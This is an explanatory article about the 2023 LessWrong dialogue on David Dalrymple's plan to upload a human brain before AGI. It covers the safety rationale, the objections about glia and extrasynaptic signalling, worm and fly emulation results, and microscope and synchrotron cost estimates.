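# "Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?": the 2023 dialogue on copying human minds before AGI

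## The dialogue, the plan and the people who disagree about it

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a written conversation among four people, published in early November 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often write about the dangers of advanced AI. The participants discuss a proposal by David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as "davidad", to scan a human brain in enough detail to run it on computers before anyone builds an AI that people cannot control. Copies of the scanned person could then work on AI safety faster than any living researcher.

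Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's signals, and they pass those signals to one another at junctions called synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a sceptical memo. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, and connectomics is the making of such maps. Biologists have had the connectome of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, for nearly forty years, but nobody has yet turned it into a program that does everything the worm does.

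A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's parts and how they interact, closely enough to behave as the brain does. An upload is a whole-brain emulation of one particular person. The memo splits the job of making one into two parts. The first is scanning, which captures the state of one particular brain, including which neurons connect, through what kind of synapse, and how strongly. The second is knowing the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change over time, because the scan can't be run as a model without them.

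Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend. The case for uploading rests on the fear that AGI will arrive before anyone solves alignment.

### From a workshop near Oxford to the dialogue

Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a roadmap for whole-brain emulation in 2008. For years afterwards, people worried about AI tended to regard emulation before AGI as "desirable but unrealistic", as Steven Byrnes put it in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival.) Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, thought that anyone working towards an emulation would probably learn how the brain learns, and that somebody would use that knowledge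 to build an AI before the first upload was ready.

By 2023 many people had moved their forecasts of AGI closer, and some began to ask whether emulation could speed up too. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies, invited thirty researchers to Oxfordshire on 22 and 23 May to discuss the question. Sandberg and the institute's head, Allison Duettmann, chaired the meeting. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) set three conditions for the strategy of developing emulation before AGI to be viable. AGI must be far enough away for emulation to arrive first, a concerted effort must be able to speed emulation up considerably, and speeding it up must not create new risks or ethical problems.

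The first two conditions amount to a single race, and the workshop participants disagreed about how long it would last. Dalrymple assumed ten years. Lisa Thiergart, another speaker, had cut her estimate for the arrival of dangerous AI from ten years to five. The participants also voted to give small grants to their favorite projects. First prize was $3,000 towards a survey of methods for imaging neurons, synapses and the proteins on them, which suggests the field was still far from a moonshot.

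Dalrymple took about ten minutes at this workshop to lay out his plan, in *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines*. He had studied computer architecture at MIT and biophysics at Harvard. He had also led a project on the nervous system of *C. elegans*, funded by Larry Page and Peter Thiel, so he knew from experience how hard even the worm was to work on. He called the proposal the first he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.

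The LessWrong user jacobjacob thought the plan "huge if true". He found that few people knew of it, and that those who did raised objections that he could not answer himself or from the talk, so he arranged the dialogue. Besides Dalrymple, he invited Sandberg, because of the 2008 roadmap and the workshop, and Thiergart, who had written about emulation. Thiergart worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk organisation.

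### Why run researchers faster?

People who fear a misaligned AGI usually see two ways to improve the odds: slow down AI, or speed up alignment research relative to it. Jacobjacob presented uploading as a third way, in which the researchers stay as they are but run faster.

Making researchers think faster is different from hiring more of them. Ten new colleagues can test ten ideas at once, but they can't speed up an idea that takes five years of thought to reach. An upload running at five times human speed would get through those five years in one. Uploads could also be copied, so a single scan could supply as many workers as the available computers could run, all with the same training and, at first, the same character.

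OpenAI had a similar plan at the time, called Superalignment, to build an AI that does alignment research. The difficulty is that people would have to trust this AI before anyone had solved alignment. An upload might avoid this problem. Jacobjacob argued that a mind that began as human plausibly comes with a better guarantee than a large language model, an AI trained on vast amounts of text.

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Jacobjacob asked whether one could skip the scanning and train a giant network to predict brain activity, much as language models predict the next word. Thiergart disliked the idea because such a network might match a person's inputs and outputs while working quite differently inside, and then do something unexpected in a situation its training had not covered. An emulation, she argued, keeps the brain's own structure, and we know from billions of living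 people how that structure tends to behave. She added that this is reassuring only to the extent that the emulation is faithful.

Another participant argued that a network trained on recordings generalises from examples, so its behaviour in new situations depends partly on the learning method. Measuring the physical parts that produce the activity would instead let researchers deduce what those parts will do. That seems right, but only if the measurements include every part that matters and the rules for the parts are correct. Dalrymple's plan uses machine learning to find some of those rules, so it would not be purely deductive.

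The most vivid statement of the case for the plan comes from Byrnes, one of its critics. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), which he posted the day after the dialogue, he imagined a file that perfectly simulates one very smart and kind adult and can do nothing else. Nobody can understand the file, and any change breaks it. Its owners could run many fast copies and let them take their time building an aligned AGI. The file is safer because nobody understands it, since nobody could enlarge the copy's cortex tenfold and replace its natural drives with a wish to maximise a share price. Byrnes would love to have such a file but doesn't believe anyone can make one.

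### The plan, step by step

Methods for imaging a brain's fine structure destroy it, and methods for observing a living human brain are far too coarse to follow every cell. Dalrymple proposes collecting both structural and activity data from small samples of tissue, learning to predict activity from structure, and then taking only the destructive scan from the person. The steps below are in working order, which differs slightly from the participants' numbering.

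1. Record living tissue. Researchers grow organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue, from human cells. They keep them thin enough to see through and film them under a microscope while the neurons fire, tracking changes in voltage or calcium. Dalrymple also wanted to use slices of human brain, and to intervene in the tissue as well as watch it.

2. Preserve and slice. The same organoid, once filmed, goes under the knife. Eventually so does a whole human brain. Machines do the slicing and distribute the pieces to many microscopes working in parallel.

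3. Image the structure and the proteins. Expansion microscopy swells the preserved tissue in a gel so that light microscopes can resolve its fine structure, and fluorescent antibodies mark chosen molecules. The aim is to see the wiring and also the quantity of each important membrane protein at each place. These proteins are the receptors and channels in a neuron's membrane that turn chemical signals into electrical ones and shape them, and Dalrymple thinks that wiring alone will not reveal how a neuron behaves. His talk ruled out electron microscopy with lipid stains, which shows the shapes of membranes but cannot tell one receptor from another.

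4. Learn the map from structure to activity. Each organoid now has a recording and a scan of the same cells. A machine-learning model has to turn the scan into a system of differential equations, which one can write in general form as dx/dt = F(x, u; θ). Here x is the state of all the neurons at a given moment, u is the input from outside, and θ is the set of constants that fix how each neuron and synapse responds. The scan must supply θ. If the equations then reproduce the activity on film, the map works for that tissue.

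5. Simulate. The team applies the map to the scan of the human brain and runs the resulting equations on computers.

The plan depends most on the link between its last two steps. Researchers can check the equations for an organoid against a recording of it, but they have no cell-by-cell recording of a human brain, so a map learned on specks of tissue has to hold for the whole organ. Thiergart suspected that some critical processes might appear only in a whole brain. Another speaker pointed out that organoids don't do anything, so one can only test whether a simulated organoid fires in the right patterns, whereas a simulated worm could be tested on whether it still remembered the foraging habits that the real one had learned. The plan also has no worked-out method for simulating synaptic plasticity, the lasting change in synapses that is thought to underlie most learning, so its upload might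 be unable to form new memories.

One participant worried less about any single step than about the loop that connects them. When a simulation disagrees with the recording, the fault could be in the program, the scan or the experiment, or some unknown part of the biology could be missing. A team needs a way to find the cause each time this happens, but scientists are better at solving well-defined problems than at setting up a process that generates them.

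Jacobjacob asked Dalrymple what he would do in his first week with a billion dollars if he were General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Dalrymple's reply is the closest thing in the dialogue to a work plan. He would found several research organisations, each working on one sub-problem. Two lines of work would develop barcoding, which tags many kinds of protein with distinguishable fluorescent labels. One would wash successive sets of tags through the same sample, and the other would build multicoloured tags that a microscope can read in one go. He would use a dedicated beamline at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, to test a faster way of imaging. Other teams would grow organoids with a wide range of human neural cell types, work on converting scans into equations, and design robotic assembly lines for microscopes. He would buy only a handful of microscopes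 at first.

The list also includes "Finish the C. elegans upload", which shows how early the work was. Two items are long shots, one of them neural dust, tiny implanted sensors that would report by ultrasound. His talk had listed that method, used alone, among those that would not work. Dalrymple was already working on what he called a completely different plan, with a smaller budget, at ARIA, a British government research agency, and was not going to do any of this himself. Anyone else who led it would have had a small workforce to draw on. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) counts fewer than 500 people worldwide working on brain emulation.

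### Where people part

In 2023, Dalrymple thought uploads might be possible before 2040 if funding were unlimited. He expected the most likely technical obstacle to be tagging enough membrane proteins.

Byrnes agrees with Dalrymple that the first step is to get a human connectome with as much extra data as possible. He also thinks this is the slow and expensive part, so the two could support the same project for years before their disagreement mattered. After that, Dalrymple would characterise neurons and simulate them, while Byrnes would work out what the brain's circuits are for, collect whatever data the scan had missed, and only then attempt an upload. Byrnes concedes that his route is more dangerous, because people who understand the brain that well can also build modified versions of it.

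Others doubt that uploads would arrive in time, or help much if they did. In a comment on the dialogue, jbash predicted that by the time anyone had the computing power to run an upload, something else would have used the same power to outpace it. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* takes a similar view of the timing and calls the safety case "weak". It also argues that a copied human, in circumstances no human has ever faced, would not obviously deserve more trust than an AI whose makers had designed and tested it for years.

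*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes the most hostile position. It accepts that a true emulation would be very helpful to humanity, but argues that researchers would have to make partial ones first, and that AI developers would use those long before a full emulation was ready. It concludes that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would leave the world worse off than solving none of it. In the discussion below the article, Byrnes mostly agreed about emulation research in general, but made an exception for connectomics, which he expects to teach more about alignment than about how to build a more powerful AI.

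## What an upload would have to copy

Besides its neurons and synapses, a brain contains DNA and the chemical marks on it, genes that switch one another on and off, and protein scaffolding inside every cell. No existing scanner could record all of that. Dalrymple's plan depends on an argument that a scan can leave most of it out.

### The argument from speed

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple set out what he called the standard argument that the information processing behind thought happens in membranes and synapses. People react quickly, so each neuron involved in a reaction has to respond more quickly still. Chemicals can't diffuse far in that time, because diffusion time grows with the square of the distance. A molecule that crosses the tiny gap of a synapse in a millionth of a second needs about a second to go a thousand times as far. Chemistry can carry a fast signal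 across a synapse but not much further, so any fast signal elsewhere must be electrical. Electrical signals need a difference in voltage, which in brain tissue exists only across membranes.

Dalrymple's scan has to cover proteins as well as wiring, because two neurons with the same shape could behave differently. He called it a "highly unwarranted leap" to conclude, as many people do, that a map of the brain's shapes and connections would be enough. Neuron membranes vary in the proteins they contain, and these proteins start and end each spike, the brief electrical pulse that a neuron fires, and release neurotransmitters (chemical messengers) at the far end of the cell. Dalrymple guessed that most of the many kinds of protein don't matter or are similar enough to lump together, but he bet that at least dozens differ in ways that change how a neuron processes information. Some excite the cell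 and some inhibit it, and they differ in speed and in the ions they respond to.

The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has a more convenient hypothesis. As Dalrymple described it, the human brain has only a few hundred types of cell, cells of the same type behave in roughly the same way at every synapse, and shape alone reveals the type. A team could then look up a neuron's properties instead of measuring them. Dalrymple thought this unlikely because he believed the brain stores much of its memory in the relative densities of receptors at different synapses, which a cell's type wouldn't reveal. He allowed that the size of a synapse might, with luck, reveal its receptors. To find out, researchers would still have to measure proteins in samples from every brain area and compare them with the shapes. If shape predicted the proteins well enough, the scan of the whole brain could record shape alone.

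Dalrymple guessed that there is about a 70% chance that membrane proteins will be a blocker and about a 30% chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, will be one. Both could turn out to be blockers.

### Slower processes

Readers found a gap in the argument from speed within days. The commenter Tsvi pointed out that most of what people want from a mind takes more than five minutes, which is long enough for slow chemistry to play a part. Another commenter gave an example from the worm *C. elegans*. When it learns to prefer a different temperature, part of the change happens in the signalling inside a neuron, requires new proteins and takes several hours.

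The general equation for the plan is dx/dt = F(x, u; θ). Over a few seconds the constants in θ barely change, so it doesn't matter how the cell came to have them, provided the scan can read them. Over several hours θ changes too, according to some further equation dθ/dt = G(x, θ, z), where z includes gene activity and the state of the proteins inside the cell. Dalrymple's argument is a good reason to ignore z when predicting the next few seconds of a brain's activity, but not when predicting a whole afternoon. He more or less accepts this, since he doesn't expect his uploads to form new memories.

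It is less clear whether an upload would have to copy glia. At the 2023 workshop, the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet said that they make up 80% of the cells in the cortex and that nobody has computational models of what they do, according to the Foresight Institute. Thiergart doubted that the argument from speed excludes them, since they adjust transmission at synapses and the speed at which neurons conduct signals. Dalrymple answered that glia probably compute with membrane proteins too, and that they lie inside the volume the scan has to cover anyway. If so, the scan would capture the data on glia but not the rules by which they respond. Sandberg noted that there is little research on them compared with "those glamorous neurons".

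### Signals that bypass the synapses

The most direct evidence against the argument comes from worms and concerns both fast and slow signals. Foresight Institute's *Extrasynaptic Interactions Between Neurons @ WBE Workshop 2023* reports that Barry Bentley, a bioengineering researcher, told the workshop that only about 1% of the pairs of worm neurons with correlated activity have a synapse between them. He suggested that many neurons communicate with cells they don't touch by releasing chemicals that drift to them. The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two neurons without a synapse between them can also fire together if a chain of other neurons connects them or a third neuron drives both.

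In the same week as the dialogue, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) published a much better experiment in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They activated single neurons with light and measured how the others responded, using 113 worms and covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. They then built a simulation from the worm's connectome that let signals travel along every path through the wiring. Its predictions fit the measured responses so poorly that R², which is 1 for a perfect match, was below zero. The fit remained poor even when they chose the strength and sign of each wired connection to best match the data.

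Next they tested mutant worms that have trouble releasing the contents of dense-core vesicles, small packets of messengers that drift beyond the synapse. Signals in these worms matched the wiring somewhat better than in normal worms, but still badly. So drifting messengers explain only part of the mismatch. Some of these messengers took effect in less than a second.

That last finding undermines the inference that a fast signal must be synaptic or electrical. The speed of diffusion limits only how far a signal can spread in a given time, and human neurons have close neighbours, so fast diffusing signals could also occur in human brains, even though the worm is only about 50 micrometres thick.

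Drifting messengers are a smaller problem for Dalrymple's position than for wiring-only plans, because their receptors also sit in membranes, and a scan that measured membrane proteins could include them. The scan would also have to identify which cells release which messengers, and the simulation would have to work out where they spread. This is a big job even in the worm, for which the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counts more than 300 neuropeptides (short protein-like messengers) and 461 known pairings of a neuropeptide with a receptor. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* offers a draft map of this "wireless" network, which is dense, and some of its main hubs are neurons that few people have studied.

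### Copying a brain or understanding it

Byrnes thinks anyone who tries to copy a brain without understanding it will fail because of complications like these. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he contrasted two kinds of program. A copy would be an enormous list of numbered neurons, with each one's properties, the neurons it connects to and the type of synapse at each connection. A reverse-engineered upload would look like ordinary machine-learning code, with readable algorithms and variables with names like "value function". Its builders would then load in the numbers from one person's scan, which would hold that person's memories, beliefs and desires.

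The economist Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes at length, makes the best case for copying. He argues that evolution shaped the brain to process signals reliably, so the physical quantities that carry signals ought to be fairly isolated from the cell's other processes. Engineers have already used this isolation to build artificial ears and eyes. If it holds for brain cells in general, a team needs to learn how each kind of cell transforms its signals, and a program simulating those cells will then reproduce the brain's behaviour.

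Byrnes's first example against this is the release of milk. While a mother nurses, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood. Programming that behaviour directly would take an afternoon. Gareth Leng's group and others spent decades trying to reproduce it with a model of the individual cells, because the cells weren't linked by synapses or electrical junctions. In the model that worked, published in 2008, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue. The work took decades even though the researchers had unusually easy access to the cells and knew exactly what behaviour they were looking for.

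His second example involves time. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food in future, but it won't if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum traced this in 2015 to two molecular changes in neurons of the insular cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, but one fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. Someone who recorded these neurons for ten minutes at a time, assuming that only the last few seconds mattered, couldn't make sense of the data. An upload could do without food aversions, but Byrnes suspects that something similar makes it easier to use an idea one was thinking about three hours ago, which a researcher needs to do.

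The third case is the circuit that drives a lobster's stomach. It has about thirty neurons and biologists have its connectome, yet after decades of recording and modelling they still can't fully explain how it works. Byrnes took this from *The Idea of the Brain* and admitted he hadn't checked it. The example is also slightly awkward for him, since uploading only requires reproducing a circuit, which may be possible without fully explaining it.

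The other five examples are:

- odd three-way synapses in the thalamus
- the failure to upload the worm
- neurons that store information in the cell nucleus
- glia whose gene activity follows a daily rhythm
- metabotropic receptors, which start chains of reactions inside the cell that can change almost anything about it over almost any period.

The metabotropic receptors are the most troublesome for Dalrymple. His scan could count them because they are membrane proteins, but the count wouldn't show what they do to the cell.

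Byrnes also disputes that copying a brain takes less work than reverse-engineering it. Copying requires characterising every kind of component, while reverse-engineering requires characterising every kind of circuit, and he expects the two lists to be about equally long. He expects at most a few thousand circuits, because some 20,000 genes have to specify the whole brain and the rest of the body. The same limit should apply to the components, so his argument suggests that copying would be laborious but not endless.

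Both camps want the same connectome first, and they agree that lasting changes in and around synapses account for most human learning. They disagree mainly about whether researchers could catch mistakes in their models. Leng's field found the missing mechanism because everyone knew the models should pulse, and they didn't. Byrnes doubts that a team could notice such a gap in a circuit whose purpose it didn't know.

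### How a team would find its mistakes

Sandberg thought the project was most likely to fail in the loop between living tissue, scan and simulation. Dalrymple proposed practising on organoids to address this, though he found no attempts to "upload" one in a quick search during the dialogue.

Organoids would catch many errors in scanning and modelling, but a simulation that oscillates like the organoid could still be wrong in other ways. Sandberg pointed out that almost any network with feedback will produce rhythms, and an organoid has no behaviour to check the simulation against. It also wouldn't reveal a mechanism like the one behind taste aversion unless it contained the right cells and the team recorded them for hours.

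Sandberg's "neural pretty-printer" would test the software with no biology at all. It has four steps:

1. Start with an artificial neural network that performs a known computation.
2. Convert it into a Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes a neuron's voltage through the opening and closing of its ion channels, and fold the result into a three-dimensional tangle of simulated neurons.
3. Produce a fake scan of the tangle, with the blur and gaps that a real microscope would introduce.
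4. Give only the scan to the reconstruction software and see whether the recovered network performs the original computation.

The workshop group that proposed testing the software on a fake brain estimated the cost at $750,000 over six months, according to the Foresight Institute. With a fake brain, the right answer is fully known, which it never is with real tissue. But a fake brain contains only the biology its makers thought of, so if real neurons depend on something else, the software can pass every test and still fail on a real brain.

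Sandberg also worried that endless fiddling with parameters can make a bad model fit very well. For example, if a synapse has N receptors that each pass a current g, a recording of the total current fixes only the product N × g, so a model with twice the receptors at half the strength fits equally well. If the synapse then adds ten receptors as it learns, the two models predict different changes in current, and at most one is right. A brain model has a vast number of such trade-offs. Researchers can resolve some of them by intervening, for instance by silencing a cell and seeing what changes, which is presumably why Dalrymple wanted to intervene in the tissue as well as film it.

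### What worms and flies have shown

OpenWorm, an open project launched in 2011 to emulate the worm *C. elegans*, has a simulated worm that can crawl but can't yet follow a chemical trail, seek out a temperature or learn, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Electrical measurements exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to borrow values from other species. BAAIWorm, introduced in 2024, connects 136 detailed neurons to a simulated body and zigzags towards food. Its makers checked their neuron models against recordings from five cells and let an optimiser choose the properties of the synapses so that the network's activity would look realistic. Sandberg worried about this kind of fit. No worm simulation covered by the report includes neuropeptides.

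Byrnes counts the worm as evidence that copying is very hard. Thiergart attributed part of the delay to low investment and how few people were involved. According to the report, the necessary recording methods were also immature for most of that time. The worm may also be a misleading guide to larger brains, because many of its neurons don't fire spikes and it relies heavily on signals that travel outside the synapses.

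Fruit flies have given copiers better news. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons using the fly's connectome and a prediction of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. Every neuron obeys the same rule:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds, and g is the recent input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and resets. Each spike raises or lowers g in the neurons downstream, in proportion to the number of synapses connecting them. The team had to tune only one number, the strength of a single synapse.

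When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, became active. After they shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's wiring. In the simulation, a set of taste neurons that other researchers had linked to attraction suppressed feeding, and experiments on live flies confirmed this.

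Of 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% were right. That figure slightly overstates how well the model did, because in the largest experiment, on 106 types of cell, it got about 95% right, but always answering "no effect" would have scored 87%. Without that experiment the overall figure is 84%, which is still impressive for such a simple model. The model can't show what happens when one neuron quiets another that is normally active, because its simulated neurons are silent until something excites them. It also failed on a neuron that seems to rely on neuropeptides.

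Shiu later joined Eon Systems, a company that wants to emulate a mouse brain and eventually a human one. In March 2026 Eon showed a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae when dust collects on them, and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model was essentially the one from 2024 and that its connection to a body was new.

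Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how that connection works. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensations to the brain model and reads off a handful of the neurons that send commands to the body, of which a real fly has over 1,000. The commands steer separate controllers, which had already learned to walk by imitating flies. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. They call the visual input "somewhat decorative" because it barely influences what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and Eon doesn't claim to have proved that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

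Whether this counts as an emulation depends on the definition. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires even a minimal emulation to represent the diversity of cell types, and a model that treats every neuron identically arguably doesn't. Shiu is a co-author of that report and discloses that he owns shares in Eon.

More fly demonstrations followed in September 2026, after Google and the research centre HHMI Janelia released a map of a male fly's nervous system. The map has more than 166,000 neurons, and developers soon had it playing the video game Doom, as TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reported. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code behind several of these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on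 a single track, couldn't play any other, and made little use of what it saw. The Allen Institute in Seattle reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish within three to eight years.

None of this settles the dispute between Dalrymple and Seung. Shiu's results suggest that wiring explains much of innate reflexes, even without protein densities. But Dalrymple wanted the proteins mainly because of memory, and feeding and grooming reflexes hardly test memory. A proper test would be to teach an animal something, scan it, and see whether the emulation remembers. The second prize at the 2023 workshop, worth $2,000, went to a proposal to try this on the simplest set of neurons that could hold a memory.

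## Scanning a human brain: methods, cost and timing

No existing machine can quickly record both a brain's wiring and its proteins. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple compared two candidates and estimated that one would cost forty times as much as the other.

### Visible light or X-rays

Ordinary light microscopes blur details finer than about 250 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. Expansion microscopy overcomes this limit by enlarging the tissue. A technician fixes a thin section of brain with chemicals, embeds it in a gel, loosens the proteins so they can move apart, and adds water. The gel swells by roughly the same factor in every direction, carrying the tissue's molecules with it. After 11-fold swelling, a microscope that resolves 250 nanometres can separate points that were originally about 23 nanometres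 apart.

The drawback is that tissue 11 times as long, wide and deep takes up 1,331 times the space, and the microscope has to photograph all of it.

Synchrotron X-rays are much faster because they penetrate deeply. Researchers can image a whole block from many angles and compute what is inside it. But X-ray imaging can distinguish only a few labels. Dalrymple said that chemists have many dyes that respond to different colours of visible light, but few kinds of atom that respond distinctively to different X-rays. A synchrotron beam also has a single wavelength, and the image shows only how much of it gets through. X-rays can damage the sample too, but Dalrymple had come to think this less likely to stop the project. He was more concerned that X-rays lack many of the well-understood imaging methods available for visible light, especially for reading multicoloured labels.

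So the fast machine would work only if the scan could do without most of the protein labels.

### Tagging dozens of proteins

A microscope can usually distinguish four to six fluorescent labels in one pass, but Dalrymple wanted to tell at least dozens of proteins apart. He had two ideas for how to do this.

Serial barcoding, which washes one set of labels after another through the sample, works only if the tissue survives the repeated washing without falling apart or changing shape. Parallel barcoding joins several dyes into one multicoloured molecule for each kind of protein. Reasoning from first principles, Dalrymple thought this might work, but he called chemistry his weakness.

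Parallel barcoding also becomes ambiguous where proteins crowd together. Suppose one kind of receptor is tagged red, a second green, and a third both colours. A spot that glows equally red and green could contain one receptor of the third kind or one each of the first two. The code is reliable only if the microscope can separate neighbouring molecules or the team knows which kinds are likely to occur together.

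The serial method has made more visible progress. In 2024, Kang and colleagues imaged more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain by staining it repeatedly, and they aligned the images from different rounds to within 25 to 39 nanometres, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The protein count is close to what Dalrymple wanted, but staining would have to become orders of magnitude faster to cover a whole brain.

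PRISM, a barcoding method from the non-profit E11 Bio, uses viruses to make neurons produce random combinations of 18 marker proteins. Each neuron's combination identifies it, so software can recognise two fragments of the same cell even across a gap. In mouse tissue this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as using a single colour. But PRISM doesn't measure receptors. The viruses also have to be given while the brain is alive, and even the better ones delivered through the bloodstream reach only 5–20% of brain cells.

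### Could shape stand in for proteins?

If shape did predict receptor densities, the whole-brain scan could use X-rays. Dalrymple called the link between shape and receptor densities a "Rosetta stone". To learn it, a team would train a model on sample pieces in which expansion microscopy had shown both, then test the model on pieces left out of the training.

The test should include animals that have learned something, and check whether the model predicts the receptors that changed. A good average score wouldn't be enough. If shape predicted 90% of the variation in receptors and memories depended on the other 10%, the upload would lose the memories.

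LICONN, an expansion method that Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, offers some early encouragement. It swells tissue about 16-fold and stains all its proteins at once, producing an image detailed enough to trace every neuron. The team also labelled a few marker proteins found at synapses and trained software to predict their locations from the all-protein image, which it did accurately on data it hadn't seen. This shows that structure reveals where synapses are and something about their kind, but not how many receptors of each type they contain, which Dalrymple needs to know.

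A single well-equipped laboratory could probably afford the full test of whether the cheaper route is feasible. LICONN imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope. At that rate, one microscope could image a thousand such samples from around the brain in about nine months, or in a few years if each sample needed several rounds of staining. Collecting good human tissue might take longer than imaging it.

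### The estimate for a whole brain

Jacobjacob asked Dalrymple to multiply the numbers together, which he hadn't done before. The formula is simple:

machine time = brain volume × (expansion factor)³ ÷ imaging speed

The human central nervous system takes up about 1,400 cubic centimetres, or 1.9 cubic metres after the tissue is expanded 11-fold in each dimension. A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin plane at a time, images about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second. One microscope would therefore take 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about six million years, to image the whole volume. Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes running non-stop. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion.

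At one per square metre, the microscopes would take up about as much floor space as Tesla's factory in Nevada. Another speaker thought mass production would cut the price. If the cost per microscope falls by 20% each time total production doubles, then after 19 doublings the last ones cost 1.4% as much as the first. But that calculation starts from the first microscope ever built. If manufacturers had already made 5,000 similar instruments, only about seven doublings would remain, and the last microscopes would cost about a fifth of today's price. According to the sceptical 2026 memo, the world makes only a few hundred research microscopes of this sort a year, so the project would need new factories.

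For the synchrotron, Dalrymple started with an imaging time of 600 seconds per cubic millimetre. Its voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, are 300 nanometres wide, so the tissue needs 11-fold expansion before synapse sizes are measurable. He then assumed that research would make imaging ten times faster. At that speed, scanning a brain would take about 3,000 beamline-years, or 300 beamlines running for ten years. At $10 million each, the beamlines would cost $3 billion, or $30 billion without the assumed speed-up.

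The tenfold gain now looks reasonable. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of roughly ten synchrotron facilities, aims to map a human brain at cellular resolution. It has reached one cubic millimetre per minute at 300 nanometres, and its next target is 12 times faster, which would cut Dalrymple's 300 beamlines to around 30. But SYNAPSE has no plans to map synapses, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes combining its speed with expansion as a theoretical proposal.

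Logan Collins, who presented the X-ray method at the Oxfordshire workshop, gave a much lower estimate, about one year of sequential imaging. Part of the difference comes from resolution. Collins's slide assumed 75-nanometre voxels, which would need only about fourfold expansion and so about a twentieth of the volume. Dalrymple thought this might give a rough connectome but not accurate synapse sizes. The rest of the difference is a factor of more than 100 in speed, which he suspected came from combining several hoped-for improvements.

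Collins replied in the comments with new estimates for 11-fold expansion and 27-nanometre voxels, still aiming for a scan in a year. A single beamline would need to image about 60 cubic millimetres of expanded tissue per second to meet that target, about 3,500 times SYNAPSE's speed.

The dialogue also mentions a much larger figure, "15 years and ~$500B", as hard to sell, but none of the speakers explains what it covers. Dalrymple's $120 billion leaves out research and operating costs and allows for imaging the tissue only once, so a fuller budget could easily be several times higher.

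### What newer methods change

At LICONN's speed on a standard microscope, scanning a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, compared with Dalrymple's figure of six million. ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet microscope costing $175,000 to $250,000, could reduce this much further because it records 946 million voxels per second, 56 times LICONN's rate. The 2026 memo divides 900,000 by 56 to get about 16,000 microscope-years.

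| Method | Machine-years | Machines for a ten-year scan | Price of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-sheet microscopes, 2023 estimate | 6 million | 600,000 | $120 billion |
| Synchrotron at its 2023 speed | 30,000 | 3,000 | $30 billion |
| Synchrotron, ten times faster | 3,000 | 300 | $3 billion |
| LICONN on a standard microscope | 900,000 | 90,000 | $18–45 billion |
| LICONN with ExA-SPIM's speed | 16,000 | 1,600 | $0.3–0.4 billion |

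The estimate in the last row is for a machine that nobody has built. ExA-SPIM is fast partly because its resolution is coarse. In tissue expanded fourfold, it resolves 250 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth. Expanding the tissue 16-fold would improve this to roughly 60 and 190, still much coarser than LICONN's 20 and 50. Its developers are working on a sharper lens, and the estimate holds only if the sharper version is as fast.

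Repeated staining raises every microscope estimate in the table, because each pass requires imaging the whole brain again. At four to six proteins per pass, 24 proteins would take four to six passes. That raises the 16,000 microscope-years to 64,000–96,000, and Dalrymple's $120 billion to $480–720 billion. Software that predicted some proteins from others, or from shape, would reduce the number of passes.

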